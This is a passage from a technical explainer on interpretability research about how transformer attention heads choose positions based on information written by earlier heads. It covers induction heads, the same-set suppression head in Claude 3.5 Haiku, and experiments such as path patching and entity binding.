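The percentages can go below zero or above 100, so they are not true fractions, but they show where the simple account failed. Its claim about keys (K-composition) held up fairly well. Its claim about queries was the weakest. The induction heads' queries also depended on what first-layer heads had written at the query position, so these heads used Q-composition too. Both queries and keys included information about several recent tokens, which fits Olah's later description of longer matches.

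Elhage and colleagues had run into the same problem. They first reported that the induction heads in their own two-layer model composed with a single previous-token head. After finding a bug in their code, they reported that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The last two revisions show how easily the earlier heads' attention patterns can mislead. Three first-layer heads attended to earlier copies of the current token, sometimes far back in the text. Because a first-layer head receives little more than token embeddings, copying from another "Democratic" gives the same result as copying from the current one, even though the pattern looks like a search through the text. The previous-token head was also irregular, and after the word "a", for example, it tended to attend two positions back.

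### Different mechanisms behind the same pattern

Induction can also work through Q-composition alone. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both versions in two-layer models. Suppose token A is at positions 5 and 20, and token B is at position 6. At position 20, a "duplicate token" head attends to the earlier A and copies its position number. The later head uses "position 5" to build a query that matches the key for position 6. It attends from the second A to B, as in the version with a previous-token head, so the heat maps would look alike. The Q-composition version works only if the residual stream contains position numbers, and models with rotary position embeddings do not put them there.

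In diffusion language models, earlier heads supply both sides of the match. These models generate text by filling in masked positions, and their heads can attend in both directions. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so the token at the query position doesn't help find a match. Catruna and Radoi found that first-layer heads copy information about neighbouring tokens to both the masked position and the position elsewhere in the text where the answer occurs. Later heads then match the two positions, one group by comparing the tokens on the left and another by comparing the tokens on the right.

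Catruna and Radoi confirmed this in six models without MLPs by splitting the attention scores into terms according to which components supplied the query and the key. They removed the normalisation so that the terms would add up. In every induction head they selected, the largest term was the one in which the same kind of first-layer head supplied both. That term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score, and no other term reached 2.4. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, though only in small models on random tokens.

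### Matching by sound and by meaning

The match can involve different tokens. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from the second piece of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". "Gleam" does not occur earlier in the text, so literal induction cannot explain this. They split the attention score into feature pairs and found that a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matched a key-side feature for "newline after an 'ee' sound". The embedding of a newline is the same after every line, so an earlier head must have brought information from "dream" to the newline.

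The head's OV circuit, by contrast, copies as it does in literal induction. Its main input is the feature "current token is a newline", and its main output is "say a newline". The head finds the position by rhyme and copies the token there. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match translations, opposites, the first items of two lists, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

A single head can combine literal and looser matches. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the attention scores of the heads involved, a "Mary" feature at the query position matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the key position. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also matched each other. They call this account a dramatic oversimplification because several other feature pairs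 contributed too.

### When nearby words reveal the reason

In literal induction, a reader can easily find the reason for the attention, even though the heat map leaves out the earlier head. Someone who sees a head attend from "urs" to "ley" can look one position to the left of "ley", find another "urs", and guess the rule. They can then easily check the guess against other repeated sequences.

The rhyming head is harder to interpret. The relevant word is again next to the attended position, but a reader comparing spellings or meanings could miss the rhyme. In the Zambia passage, the neighbouring words don't help, because the feature at "a" describes a topic and came from a word further back.

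Stored information is therefore harder to guess from the text the farther it has moved and the more abstract it is. Short distances are probably more common, since the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT was quite local.

### Testing a suspicious case

To find out whether a head attends to a position because of something stored there, one can remove the stored information and leave the text alone. The tokens at both ends stay the same, so if the attention moves, the tokens cannot be the whole explanation. The test needs a later head, a query position $i$, a key position $j$, and an earlier head $h$ that may have written the relevant information at $j$. One runs the model normally and records the attention weight $a_{ij}$. One then repeats the later head's calculation with the output of $h$ subtracted from the vector that forms the key at $j$, and records the new weight $a'_{ij}$.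 With normalisation held fixed, the two weights give back the earlier head's term:

$$\ln\frac{a_{ij}}{1-a_{ij}} - \ln\frac{a'_{ij}}{1-a'_{ij}} = t_{ij}^{h}$$

In the example with "a", "trip" and "laugh", the weight on "a" would fall from 0.93 to 0.19, and "laugh" would receive the most attention. The log odds of attending to "a" would fall by 4.0, the amount the earlier head added.

Kamath and colleagues did a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which the model normally completes with "Sally". They picked the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. At the "Sally" position, they removed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle, but only from the input those heads use to compute their attention. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. The text had not changed,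 so the stored features must have mattered. Because the experiment removed features rather than one head's output, it does not show which head wrote them.

Catruna and Radoi instead removed the output of whole heads. They gave a diffusion model a masked token between X and Y, with one earlier passage where A follows X and another where B comes before Y. The intact model gave A and B about equal probability. Removing the main previous-token head shifted its prediction towards B, and removing the main next-token head shifted it towards A. In this experiment they measured the model's predictions rather than its attention, so it tests the whole mechanism, not just the choice of position.

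The result can depend on what replaces the missing output. A later head may rely on a constant amount that an earlier head writes in every text, and deleting the earlier head's output removes that amount too. Catruna and Radoi therefore replaced each head's output with its average over texts without repetition. With this replacement, the equation gives the difference between the head's term on this text and its average term.

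Removing an earlier head's output from the residual stream, rather than only from one later head's key, affects every later component, and some of them may compensate. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads start attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

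Attention weights can also hide a change in the scores. If "trip" and "laugh" each had a score of −5, removing the earlier head's contribution would still lower the score of "a" from 4.5 to 0.5, but its weight would only fall from just under 1.00 to 0.99. The scores are therefore worth recording as well as the weights.

If neither changes, the suspected head is not responsible, but another component may have written the same information. A stricter test removes everything from the key except the token's embedding and any position information. If the head still attends to the same position, the token at that position is enough to explain why. The causal scrubbing experiment ran the equivalent test on the query, and the embedding alone recovered only 51% of the gap.

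## A worked case: the same-set suppression head in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" in the Zambia passage is in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Luger and colleagues call its behaviour same-set suppression, because a place name at the query position lowers the head's attention to positions related to the same place. They worked out part of the mechanism and do not claim to understand the whole head. "Suppression" here refers to where the head attends, whereas in copy suppression it refers to the head's effect on the output.

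### Clues in the dataset examples

Luger and colleagues first looked at the tokens with the highest average attention. Both the query list and the key list are mostly places, with some people and sports teams. These lists show which kinds of tokens the head responds to, but not which queries it pairs with which keys. A head that linked cities to their own countries could have the same lists as a head that linked cities to every country except their own.

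The passages were not much clearer. In the Zambia passage, the attended "a" has no apparent connection with Ivory Coast. In a passage about basketball, "Knicks" attends to "Kidd" but "Nets" does not. If the head linked teams to their players, we would expect the reverse, since Jason Kidd is most famous as a Net. He also played a season for the Knicks, so the example doesn't perfectly fit the opposite rule either. The passage gave reason to doubt that the head links teams to players, but it didn't establish another relation.

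### Sentences written to test the guess

Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences containing one item that belongs with the query word and one that doesn't. From "Madrid", the head attends to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. From "Europe", it attends to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. This suggests that the head avoids several kinds of match, such as a club with its player and a continent with its countries. But two sentences could fit the pattern by chance, and the researchers wrote them with the pattern already in mind.

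A systematic test used 185 generated sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which four cities belong to the country and one is foreign. An invented example is "Lyon, Marseille, Osaka, Nice and Toulouse are all cities in France". In 98% of the sentences, or about 181, the head's attention from the country went more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This would happen in about 37 sentences if the head's attention did not depend on which country each city was in. The pattern is therefore clear for sentences like these, but the test compares the five cities only with each other, so it does not show what share of the head's attention went to cities.

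The foreign city, however, is both outside the country named at the end and the odd one out in the list. An earlier head might have marked Osaka as the odd one out before the model reached "France", and the later head might be attending to that mark. Ending the same list with "Japan" would separate the two explanations. "Japan" should attend less to Osaka than to the French cities if the head avoids matches, but most to Osaka if the head selects the odd one out. Luger and colleagues report no such sentences for cities, but their next measurement addresses the problem because it uses no lists.

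### Why a match lowers the score

The researchers ran the model on "The country X" for each country and recorded the head's query. They also ran it on "The city X is well known" for each city and recorded the head's key. They then subtracted the average query over all countries from each query, and the average key over all cities from each key, to remove what all countries or all cities have in common. Finally, they calculated the cosine similarity between the queries and keys, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

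Between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, the average cosine was −0.47. For cities elsewhere it was +0.01. To see what this does to the attention, write the query for country $c$ as the average query $\bar q$ plus a part $u_c$ specific to that country, and the key for city $t$ as the average key $\bar k$ plus a part $v_t$ specific to that city. Their dot product is

$$q_c \cdot k_t = \bar q \cdot \bar k + u_c \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot v_t + u_c \cdot v_t$$

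The first two terms are the same for every city, so they don't affect how the softmax divides attention among cities. The third term shifts the score of city $t$ by the same amount for every country. Only $u_c \cdot v_t$ depends on whether the country and the city belong together. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and their cosine, so it is clearly negative for a country's own cities and close to zero for the rest.

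Suppose the product of the two lengths, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, is 6, and the rest of the score is the same for all five cities. The last term then adds −2.82 to the score of each French city and 0.06 to the score of Osaka. Of the attention that goes to the five cities, Osaka receives 0.82 and each French city just under 0.05. Osaka receives the most mainly because the last term lowers the French cities' scores, since it hardly raises Osaka's own, so "suppression" describes the effect better than "attraction to foreign cities".

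The cosines alone do not give the real weights, because they leave out the lengths and the third term. The third term might explain the few sentences in which a home city won. If the head favours Paris in general, for instance, Paris could beat a foreign city despite the penalty.

The negative sign comes from the head, not its input. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have an average cosine of +0.17, presumably because "France" and "Lyon" share some France features. The head can reverse this relation because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are separate matrices. If $W_Q$ maps a "France" direction to a vector $g$ and $W_K$ maps the same direction to $-g$, their dot product is $-\lVert g \rVert^2$, so the score falls as both positions represent France more strongly.

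A head in GPT-2 small does something similar with single words. *The Self-Hating Attention Head*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that head 5 in layer 1 attends from "dog" to other animals but not to another "dog". The post traces this to negative eigenvalues of the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$, which are directions in which two similar vectors lower each other's score. About half of the eigenvalues are negative (33 of 64), which is unremarkable, but changing them gives better evidence. Scaling the negative eigenvalues down to zero or reversing their sign raised words' scores with themselves, while words of the same category still scored highly with each other. This head needs only the token's embedding and the output of the first MLP, so a head can suppress matches without using anything that an earlier head copied.

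Kamath and colleagues found that eigenvalues also tend to be negative in some heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to mismatches, such as a red banana. Nobody has reported the eigenvalues of the same-set suppression head. Changing them and rerunning the 185 sentences would show whether any negative ones cause the preference for foreign cities.

### Passages that do not fit

With the pattern in mind, Luger and colleagues went back to the passages where the head is active. When they had done this with the line-width head, its three behaviours were easy to recognise in one passage after another. This head's behaviour was much harder to recognise. Some passages have nothing to do with places. In others, the head attends between places in the same region, with no odd one out. In many more, the researchers could not tell without closer study whether the pattern was present. They concluded that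 same-set suppression is part of what the head does with places, but that they cannot cleanly separate it from the head's other behaviour.

Attention between places in the same region may still be consistent with suppression, because if every place in a passage matches the query, the head may attend to the one it suppresses least. The scores before softmax would help to test this explanation. If it is right, the country-specific part of the score should be negative in these passages even where the attention weight is large.

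The account also lacks a figure for how much of the head's activity it covers, such as the one McDougall and colleagues gave for copy suppression. Producing one would require a written rule and a random sample of passages, including some where the head is only weakly active. People or a second model could then count how often the rule predicts the head's attention. Luger and colleagues suggest this kind of check for a different head, which answers multiple-choice questions, but say they lack a precise enough description to check. This head's description has the same problem, since "same set" would have to cover clubs, countries, continents and perhaps much else.

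### The attention from "Ivory" to "a"

Luger and colleagues next returned to the Zambia passage and applied QK attribution to the score between "Ivory" and "a". The pair of features that contributed most, Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and Zambian at "a", raised the score. Ivory Coast is the only country in the passage besides Zambia. As in the city sentences, then, the head attended between two positions related to different places.

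The two cases are similar, but they differ in which position is the odd one out. In the city sentences, the query country matches most of the list, and the head attends to the city that doesn't fit. In the Zambia passage, the query country is the odd one out, and the head attends to a position that fits the rest of the text. This did not surprise Luger and colleagues, because they regard the city sentences as one narrow case of a broader behaviour. The cases are alike if one looks only at the query and the key, which concern different countries in both.

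In the city sentences, the head suppresses four of the five cities, which explains why it attends to the fifth. But when the query is Ivory Coast, it suppresses nothing in a text about Zambia. Suppression alone therefore doesn't explain why the head chooses "a" over other positions with Zambian content, such as "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit that appears before "a".

It also does not explain why the main feature pair raised the score. The average cosine for cities in other countries was close to zero, which by itself would make a mismatched pair contribute almost nothing. Perhaps the head attends more to places in general, and a match cancels this effect. The cosines would not show the general effect, because subtracting the averages removed whatever all countries share and whatever all cities share. An "a" that holds Zambian features would then receive more attention than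 an ordinary "a", except when the query is also Zambian. This fits the lists of top tokens, which consist mostly of places, but it is only a conjecture.

One could test the conjecture by calculating, from the head's weights, the coupling between many pairs of country features. The coupling should be positive for pairs from different countries and much lower or negative for pairs from the same country. Explaining the choice of "a" would also require splitting the scores of its competitors. QK attribution also gives the negative contributions at other positions, but Kamath and colleagues have to look through them by hand to find the important ones.

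### Replacing the country

To test whether a mismatch matters in this passage, Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with other place names and recorded the attention to "a". The odds in the last column (the weight on "a" divided by the weight on everything else) follow from their figures:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" | Odds compared with Zambia |
|---|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 | 77 times |
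| Median of 51 other African countries | 0.27 | 4.3 times |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
| Zambia | 0.08 | 1 |

Because "a" comes before the country name, the vector at "a" is the same in every version, so any change in its score must come from the query. The weight is low for Lusaka, which shares a country with "Zambia" but is a different word, so whatever lowers the attention seems to depend on meaning and not on the word "Zambia".

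A mismatch of countries still explains only part of the 0.87 weight. For half of the 51 countries, the weight on "a" was 0.27 or less, although all of them differ from Zambia just as Ivory Coast does. Going from Zambia to a typical other country multiplies the odds of attending to "a" by about 4, and going from there to Ivory Coast multiplies them by another 18. Most of the difference between Ivory Coast and Zambia is therefore also a difference between Ivory Coast and the rest of Africa.

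Part of the gap may come from how the researchers found the passage. They were browsing text on which the head is active, and they picked this case because its attention was strong and puzzling. A passage chosen this way would tend to score higher with its original wording than with other countries swapped in, even if countries differed only for incidental reasons. Choosing passages without looking at the head's attention, swapping the countries in all of them and comparing the averages would avoid this bias.

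"Ivory" is also only the first word of a two-word name, while most of the replacements have one-word names. The head acts at "Ivory", before information from "Coast" is available, so it may be responding to the start of an unfinished name as well as to the country. If so, the weights for countries such as Burkina Faso and Sierra Leone should be closer to 0.87 than the weights for countries such as Ghana and Kenya. A third possibility is that other features at "Ivory" raised the score, since the Ivory Coast and Zambian pair was only the largest of many contributions. Repeating the QK attribution for each replacement would show which contributions disappear when Ivory Coast is replaced.

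The recorded weights also don't show whether "Zambia" suppresses "a". A new query changes the scores of all the positions, so the weight on "a" could fall to 0.08 because "Zambia" lowers the score of "a" or because it raises the score of another position. Only the first would be suppression. The scores of "a" and the other positions before softmax would distinguish the two.

### Where the Zambian features came from

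To find which head had written the Zambian features at "a", Luger and colleagues searched the earlier text, where "chikumbuso" was the only Zambia-related token. They used HeadVis to rank heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and looked at the OV circuit of one of the high-ranking heads. That head writes the same Zambian features that the same-set suppression head reads in the key at "a", which makes this a case of K-composition.

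The proposed mechanism therefore has two steps:

1. An earlier head, working at "a", attends to "chikumbuso" and writes Zambian features at "a".
2. At "Ivory", the later head's query interacts with those features, and the head attends to "a".

The evidence for the first step is fairly direct. The earlier head's attention connects the right two positions, and the head writes the features that the QK attribution had already identified, so it probably matters. But the published account doesn't report how much of the Zambian features at "a" came from this head rather than from other heads or MLPs, or explain why the head attends from "a" to the name of a nonprofit. Its attention pattern may be as hard to interpret from the tokens as the later head's.

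The evidence for the second step is the QK attribution and the country swaps. It shows that the later head's attention depends on the country at the query position and that Zambian features contribute to the score. The swaps changed the query but left everything at "a" in place. Luger and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed what the earlier head had written, so their evidence does not show what would happen to the later head's attention without it.

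### Testing the earlier head

The most direct test is to subtract the earlier head's output from the vector that forms the later head's key at "a". If the mechanism is right, the weight of 0.87 should fall. One could then repeat the subtraction with "Zambia" in place of "Ivory Coast". In that case the features should lower the score or add very little to it, so removing them should raise the weight or barely change it. We would not expect this difference between the two queries if the subtraction merely damaged the vector at "a".

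*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that automates the search for what to remove. ACC++ splits the vectors on the query or key side into pieces, each written by one earlier component in one direction that the head's QK circuit can read. It ranks the pieces by their estimated effect on a chosen attention weight, then removes them one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. If the head that attends to "chikumbuso" is as important as it seems, pieces of its output should be among the first removed. If the weight stays high until the method has also removed pieces written by several other heads, the proposed mechanism is incomplete.

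Another approach is to edit the text so that the earlier head writes something else. One would replace "chikumbuso" with the name of a charity from another country, such as Ghana, and check that Ghanaian features appear at "a". The mechanism then makes opposite predictions for two queries:

| Query country | "a" in the original passage | "a" after the change to a Ghanaian charity |
|---|---|---|
| Zambia | 0.08 | Should rise, because the countries no longer match |
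| Ghana | Among the 51 countries with a median of 0.27 | Should fall, because the countries now match |

However, the edit would change every position after the charity's name, not just "a". Path patching avoids this problem. As *HydraHead* (2026) describes it, path patching first runs the model on the edited text and records what the earlier head sends to the later one. It then runs the model on the original text, substituting only that recorded signal at the later head's input. Any change in the later head's attention comes from the connection between the two heads. For the Zambia passage, the substitution would apply only to the key at "a".

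An experiment on a model that takes both images and text shows how much can be learned by changing queries and keys separately. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They ran the model on two different images with two different questions and copied parts of the first run into the second. Copying the queries of eight heads made the model look for the shape from the first question in 81.0% of cases. Copying the image keys of eight heads instead made it keep the second question but use the first image's layout in 83.1% of cases. Copying both made it select the same panel as the first run in 95.0% of cases. The country swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku correspond to changing only the queries, and the matching experiment on the keys is missing.

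### Whether the attention affects the output

Luger and colleagues describe where the same-set suppression head attends, but not what it copies from there or what the model uses it for. A head that picks out things that don't belong could help a model notice a false statement or a change of topic, but these are guesses. Attending to "a" may have little effect on the model's predictions, despite the weight of 0.87.

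One way to find out is to block the attention between the two positions and measure how the output changes. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, did this for two or three heads in each of eight models. They used multiple-choice questions, such as who should present a cultural tradition. The heads attended from a group's name, such as "Indian", to an item from its culture, such as the Holi festival. Floro and Benedetto set the attention scores between those positions to minus infinity, so the weights after softmax were zero. This weakened the models' tendency to pick the associated group by 9% to 23%. Blocking the same heads' attention from an unrelated group's name did not weaken it, and neither did blocking the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

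The same controls would suit the Zambia passage. Blocking the head's attention from "Ivory" to "a" should change the model's next-word predictions more than blocking its attention from "Ivory" to another common word nearby, or blocking the same pair of positions in other heads. Since nobody knows what the head is for, the first step would be to see which predictions change. If none do, the passage still shows why a head attends to a position, but it shows little about what the head is for.

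### Looking for similar heads in open models

Outside researchers cannot run most of these tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights. The hosted HeadVis demo covers a subset of the model's heads and includes stored attributions for a few of the published examples. Looking for a similar head in an open model would be more practical, for example by searching the HeadVis pages from Lin and Chanin for mid-layer heads whose top tokens are mostly places.

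The 185-sentence test and the comparison of queries with keys need only the model's weights and ordinary runs on short texts. Splitting a score into features also requires a trained sparse dictionary, as Luger and colleagues note in their code's documentation, and many open models lack one at the layer where a promising head is. The 14 dictionaries that Lin and Chanin announced alongside the HeadVis pages each cover a single layer. Removing an earlier head's output needs no dictionary, so the experiment missing from the Haiku study would be one of the easier ones to run on an open model.

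## Other heads whose choice depends on stored information

On several other tasks, researchers have changed the stored information while leaving the text alone, which nobody did with the information at "a" in the Zambia study. The stored information ranges from whether an answer is correct to where a word comes in a list. Attention sinks show that a head can depend on stored information even when no earlier head wrote it.

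### Picking the right option

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The prompt ended with an opening bracket, which the model completed with "B". A fairly small group of heads attended from the end of the prompt to option B and carried its letter to the output. A heat map for one of these heads would link a bracket to part of an option, but this wouldn't explain the choice, because all three options consist of a letter and a year.

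When Kamath and colleagues split the heads' scores into feature pairs, they found a "correct answer" feature on the key side. It interacted with the constant part of the query, which gives the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers. It also interacted with a query-side feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthens this tendency.

On the key side, they then subtracted the "correct answer" feature from the tokens of option B, and in two further experiments they also added it to option A or option C. Moving the feature to a wrong option moved the model's answer to that option, although the years in the text stayed the same.

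The edits for each option ran from the start of its year to the start of the next option's year, so the edits for option B included the label "(C)". A head could therefore attend to the letter C while selecting B, and someone reading the heat map would guess the wrong option.

Kamath and colleagues could only partly trace the "correct answer" feature to its source. It seemed to combine a feature at the option itself, for 1945 as the end of the war, with "end of World War 2" features in the question. Information must have moved from the question to the option, but they couldn't see how because that step was in the dictionary's error terms. The experiments therefore show that the heads depend on a stored feature, but not which earlier heads helped to write it.

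### The same head on ordinary text

Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads, the multiple-choice answer selection head, on broad text. They could not tell what it does from its top passages and PCA plots, so they turned to feature pairs. In a passage of dialogue and in a function for classifying sentiment, they found the same arrangement as in the multiple-choice question. The key-side feature marked some content as relevant, and the query-side feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit then copied what was at the attended position.

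The features differed between passages. For example, the multiple-choice query feature and the sentiment key feature were never active together. The head could therefore have one general behaviour or many separate ones that happen to look alike.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and looked for other features that the matrix maps to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in many contexts besides multiple choice. These features are almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream, so the key matrix aligns them. The query matrix does the same to features on the query side.

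A small invented example shows how a matrix can do this. Let $a$, $b$ and $r$ be three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, where $r$ stands for "relevant content", and take two features

$$f_1 = 0.98\,a + 0.2\,r, \qquad f_2 = 0.98\,b + 0.2\,r$$

Their cosine similarity is 0.04 because they share only the small $r$ part. If $W_K$ shrinks the $a$ and $b$ parts to a tenth of their length and leaves $r$ unchanged, the cosine similarity between the resulting keys is 0.81. The head would then treat two quite different features as nearly the same.

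This supports the view that the answer selection head has one general behaviour. When Luger and colleagues did the same analysis for the line-width head, starting from a feature for years, the closest features were all about years, not the head's other behaviours. They still have doubts about the answer selection head because they looked at only a handful of examples and did not survey it systematically.

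### When the query position holds the information

Kamath and colleagues also found cases where the token at the query position was misleading. In one, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in French, for the opposite of "petit" (small), with a prompt that ended in an opening quotation mark. The model answered "grand". The heads that turned "small" into "large" relied partly on features for "opposite" at the query position. The token there was only a quotation mark, so the information presumably came from the word "contraire" earlier in the prompt. When the researchers weakened these features, the model suggested synonyms of "petit" instead.

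Other heads in the same model check whether a statement is right. In prompts like "18+5=23?", some heads attend more strongly from the answer ("23") to the "5" when the sum is correct, and others when it is wrong. Whether the sum is correct also depends on the 18, so it can't be determined from those two tokens alone. The attention depends on an interaction between a query-side feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 and the feature for "5".

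Kamath and colleagues tested these heads on the statement that a banana is yellow. At the word "yellow", they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, but only in the input to the heads' queries. The heads that respond to agreement then attended less to "banana", and the heads that respond to disagreement attended more. The model's answer changed from yes to no, although the word in the text was still "yellow".

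### Finding an item in a list

To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", a model has to keep track of which person goes with which food. Researchers call this entity binding. The heads that fetch the answer attend to "Ann" and skip "Pete". Looking for a name would not explain that choice, although a heat map would suggest that the heads do only that.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested three kinds of information that could lead a model to the right item. It could store the number of the pair (the second pair), the word in the question (the pair that contains "pie"), or a pointer to the answer itself. To separate them, the researchers ran a model on two texts and copied the vector at the last position of one run into the other:

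- **Original text:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Text that supplies the vector:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The original answer is "tea". The answer after copying depends on what the vector contains:

| Information in the copied vector | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Second pair | jam |
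| The pair with Ann | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran this experiment on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with lists of up to 20 groups. All three kinds of information affected the answers. The group's number dominated at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the remaining errors came from neighbouring groups, so the model seems to have only approximate information about the group's position in the list.

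In the middle of the list, which information is useful depends on word order. If the answer comes last in its group, earlier heads can copy the word that the question mentions forward to the answer's position, and the model can use that copy to find the answer. If the answer comes first, the model relies mainly on the pointer, because no head copies backwards.

To distinguish a pointer from the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, "cod", that did not occur in the original text. The model did not output "cod" when they copied the vector from the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they copied the vector from one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the vector contained something that could only work by matching a position in the text.

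They also combined the three kinds of information in a simple formula that predicts how the model divides its probability among the items. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the predictions scored 0.95 on average for Gemma 2 2B. A formula that used only the group's number scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every item the same probability.

The best evidence that earlier heads supply the pointer comes from blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B. In layers 8 to 12, the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token right after it, which reduced accuracy to 6% on questions that depend on the pointer. When the model could use the word in the question instead, blocking that word's attention to every item in the list left accuracy at 90%. The information a later head needs may come from an earlier head or from the token itself,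 depending on the question. These experiments blocked attention in whole layers, so they don't identify the individual heads.

### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of information, such as "first character", to two positions. One copy, the address, sits next to content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a position later in the text. A head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address, so it attends to the address's position and copies the content there. In the simple account of induction heads, by contrast, an earlier head only has to write to the key position, because the current token supplies the query.

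The researchers tested this on short stories about what two characters believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, Llama 3 70B answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second story's run into the first story's run. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the answer became "tea", as expected if the vector already held the answer. When they copied it at any layer between 34 and 52, the answer became "beer", which isn't in the second story. At those layers the vector evidently encoded "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

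In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues changed the information stored at the drinks. They reversed the order of the story's two sentences, ran the model, and copied the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" into the positions of the same words in the original run. Because each vector replaced one for the same word, the swap mainly changed the information about order. In layers 33 to 38, it usually changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

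Some stories also mention that one character can see what the other does. Editing the vectors at that sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did editing those at the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither edit was enough alone, but editing both places together worked, as one would expect if the pointer and address have to match.

Prakash and colleagues used 80 pairs of stories for each experiment, and the model answered questions about all of them correctly without intervention. They found similar results in two other models. However, the stories had only two characters and two objects. The interventions also replaced vectors rather than the output of particular heads, so they support the proposed mechanism but don't show which heads carry it out.

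*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports related experiments on CodeLlama 13B, using texts that list the contents of boxes and then change them. When an object is removed from its box, the model stores a tag at the object that marks it as removed. Editing the tag at the object changed the model's predictions, but editing at the box's label did not. The label would therefore be the wrong place to look for this information, even though a question about the box mentions the label.

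### Summaries at punctuation marks

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that commas and full stops can hold a summary of the preceding text. A head that attends to them may therefore be reading that summary, even though its attention often looks like a default for when it has nothing useful to copy. The researchers identified a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative sentiment. This direction was active at emotional words, but also at commas, full stops and neutral nouns.

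"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" reports that removing the sentiment direction from a model while it classified film reviews as positive or negative eliminated 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas eliminated 36%. In a similar task on GPT-2 small, heads 7.1 and 7.5 write a summary of the sentiment at the word "movie". Later heads attend to that position as well as to the emotional words themselves. A heat map might therefore make these later heads seem to be looking up the topic of the review, when they are reading the sentiment stored at "movie".

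But these results don't show that the stored sentiment attracts the later heads' attention. A head might attend to commas only because they are commas and copy whatever sentiment it finds there, which would be V-composition.

Later work suggests that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer simple logic questions. They then zeroed either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the other vectors. The punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

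Some of the effect in GPT-2 arises because the question mark comes last in these prompts. Language models normally make their prediction at the last position, so it would matter in late layers anyway. The results for full stops are more informative. Chauhan and colleagues took the vector at the first full stop in one text and put it into another, then asked about the sentence it came from. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the transplanted sentence rose from about 20% to 60% at layer 4, then fell back. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

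*LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well one can reconstruct the preceding text from the vector at a single token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best for punctuation and determiners (words such as "a" and "the"), and worst for nouns. One might therefore expect the "a" in the Zambia passage to store a lot of context, whether or not any head uses it.

### A head that seems to go by position

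Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small gives almost all its attention to the previous token. GPT-2 adds a vector for the position number to each embedding, but averaging these vectors in groups of ten barely changes the head's pattern. Ten neighbouring positions then share the same vector, so comparing position numbers doesn't seem enough to explain how the head finds the previous token.

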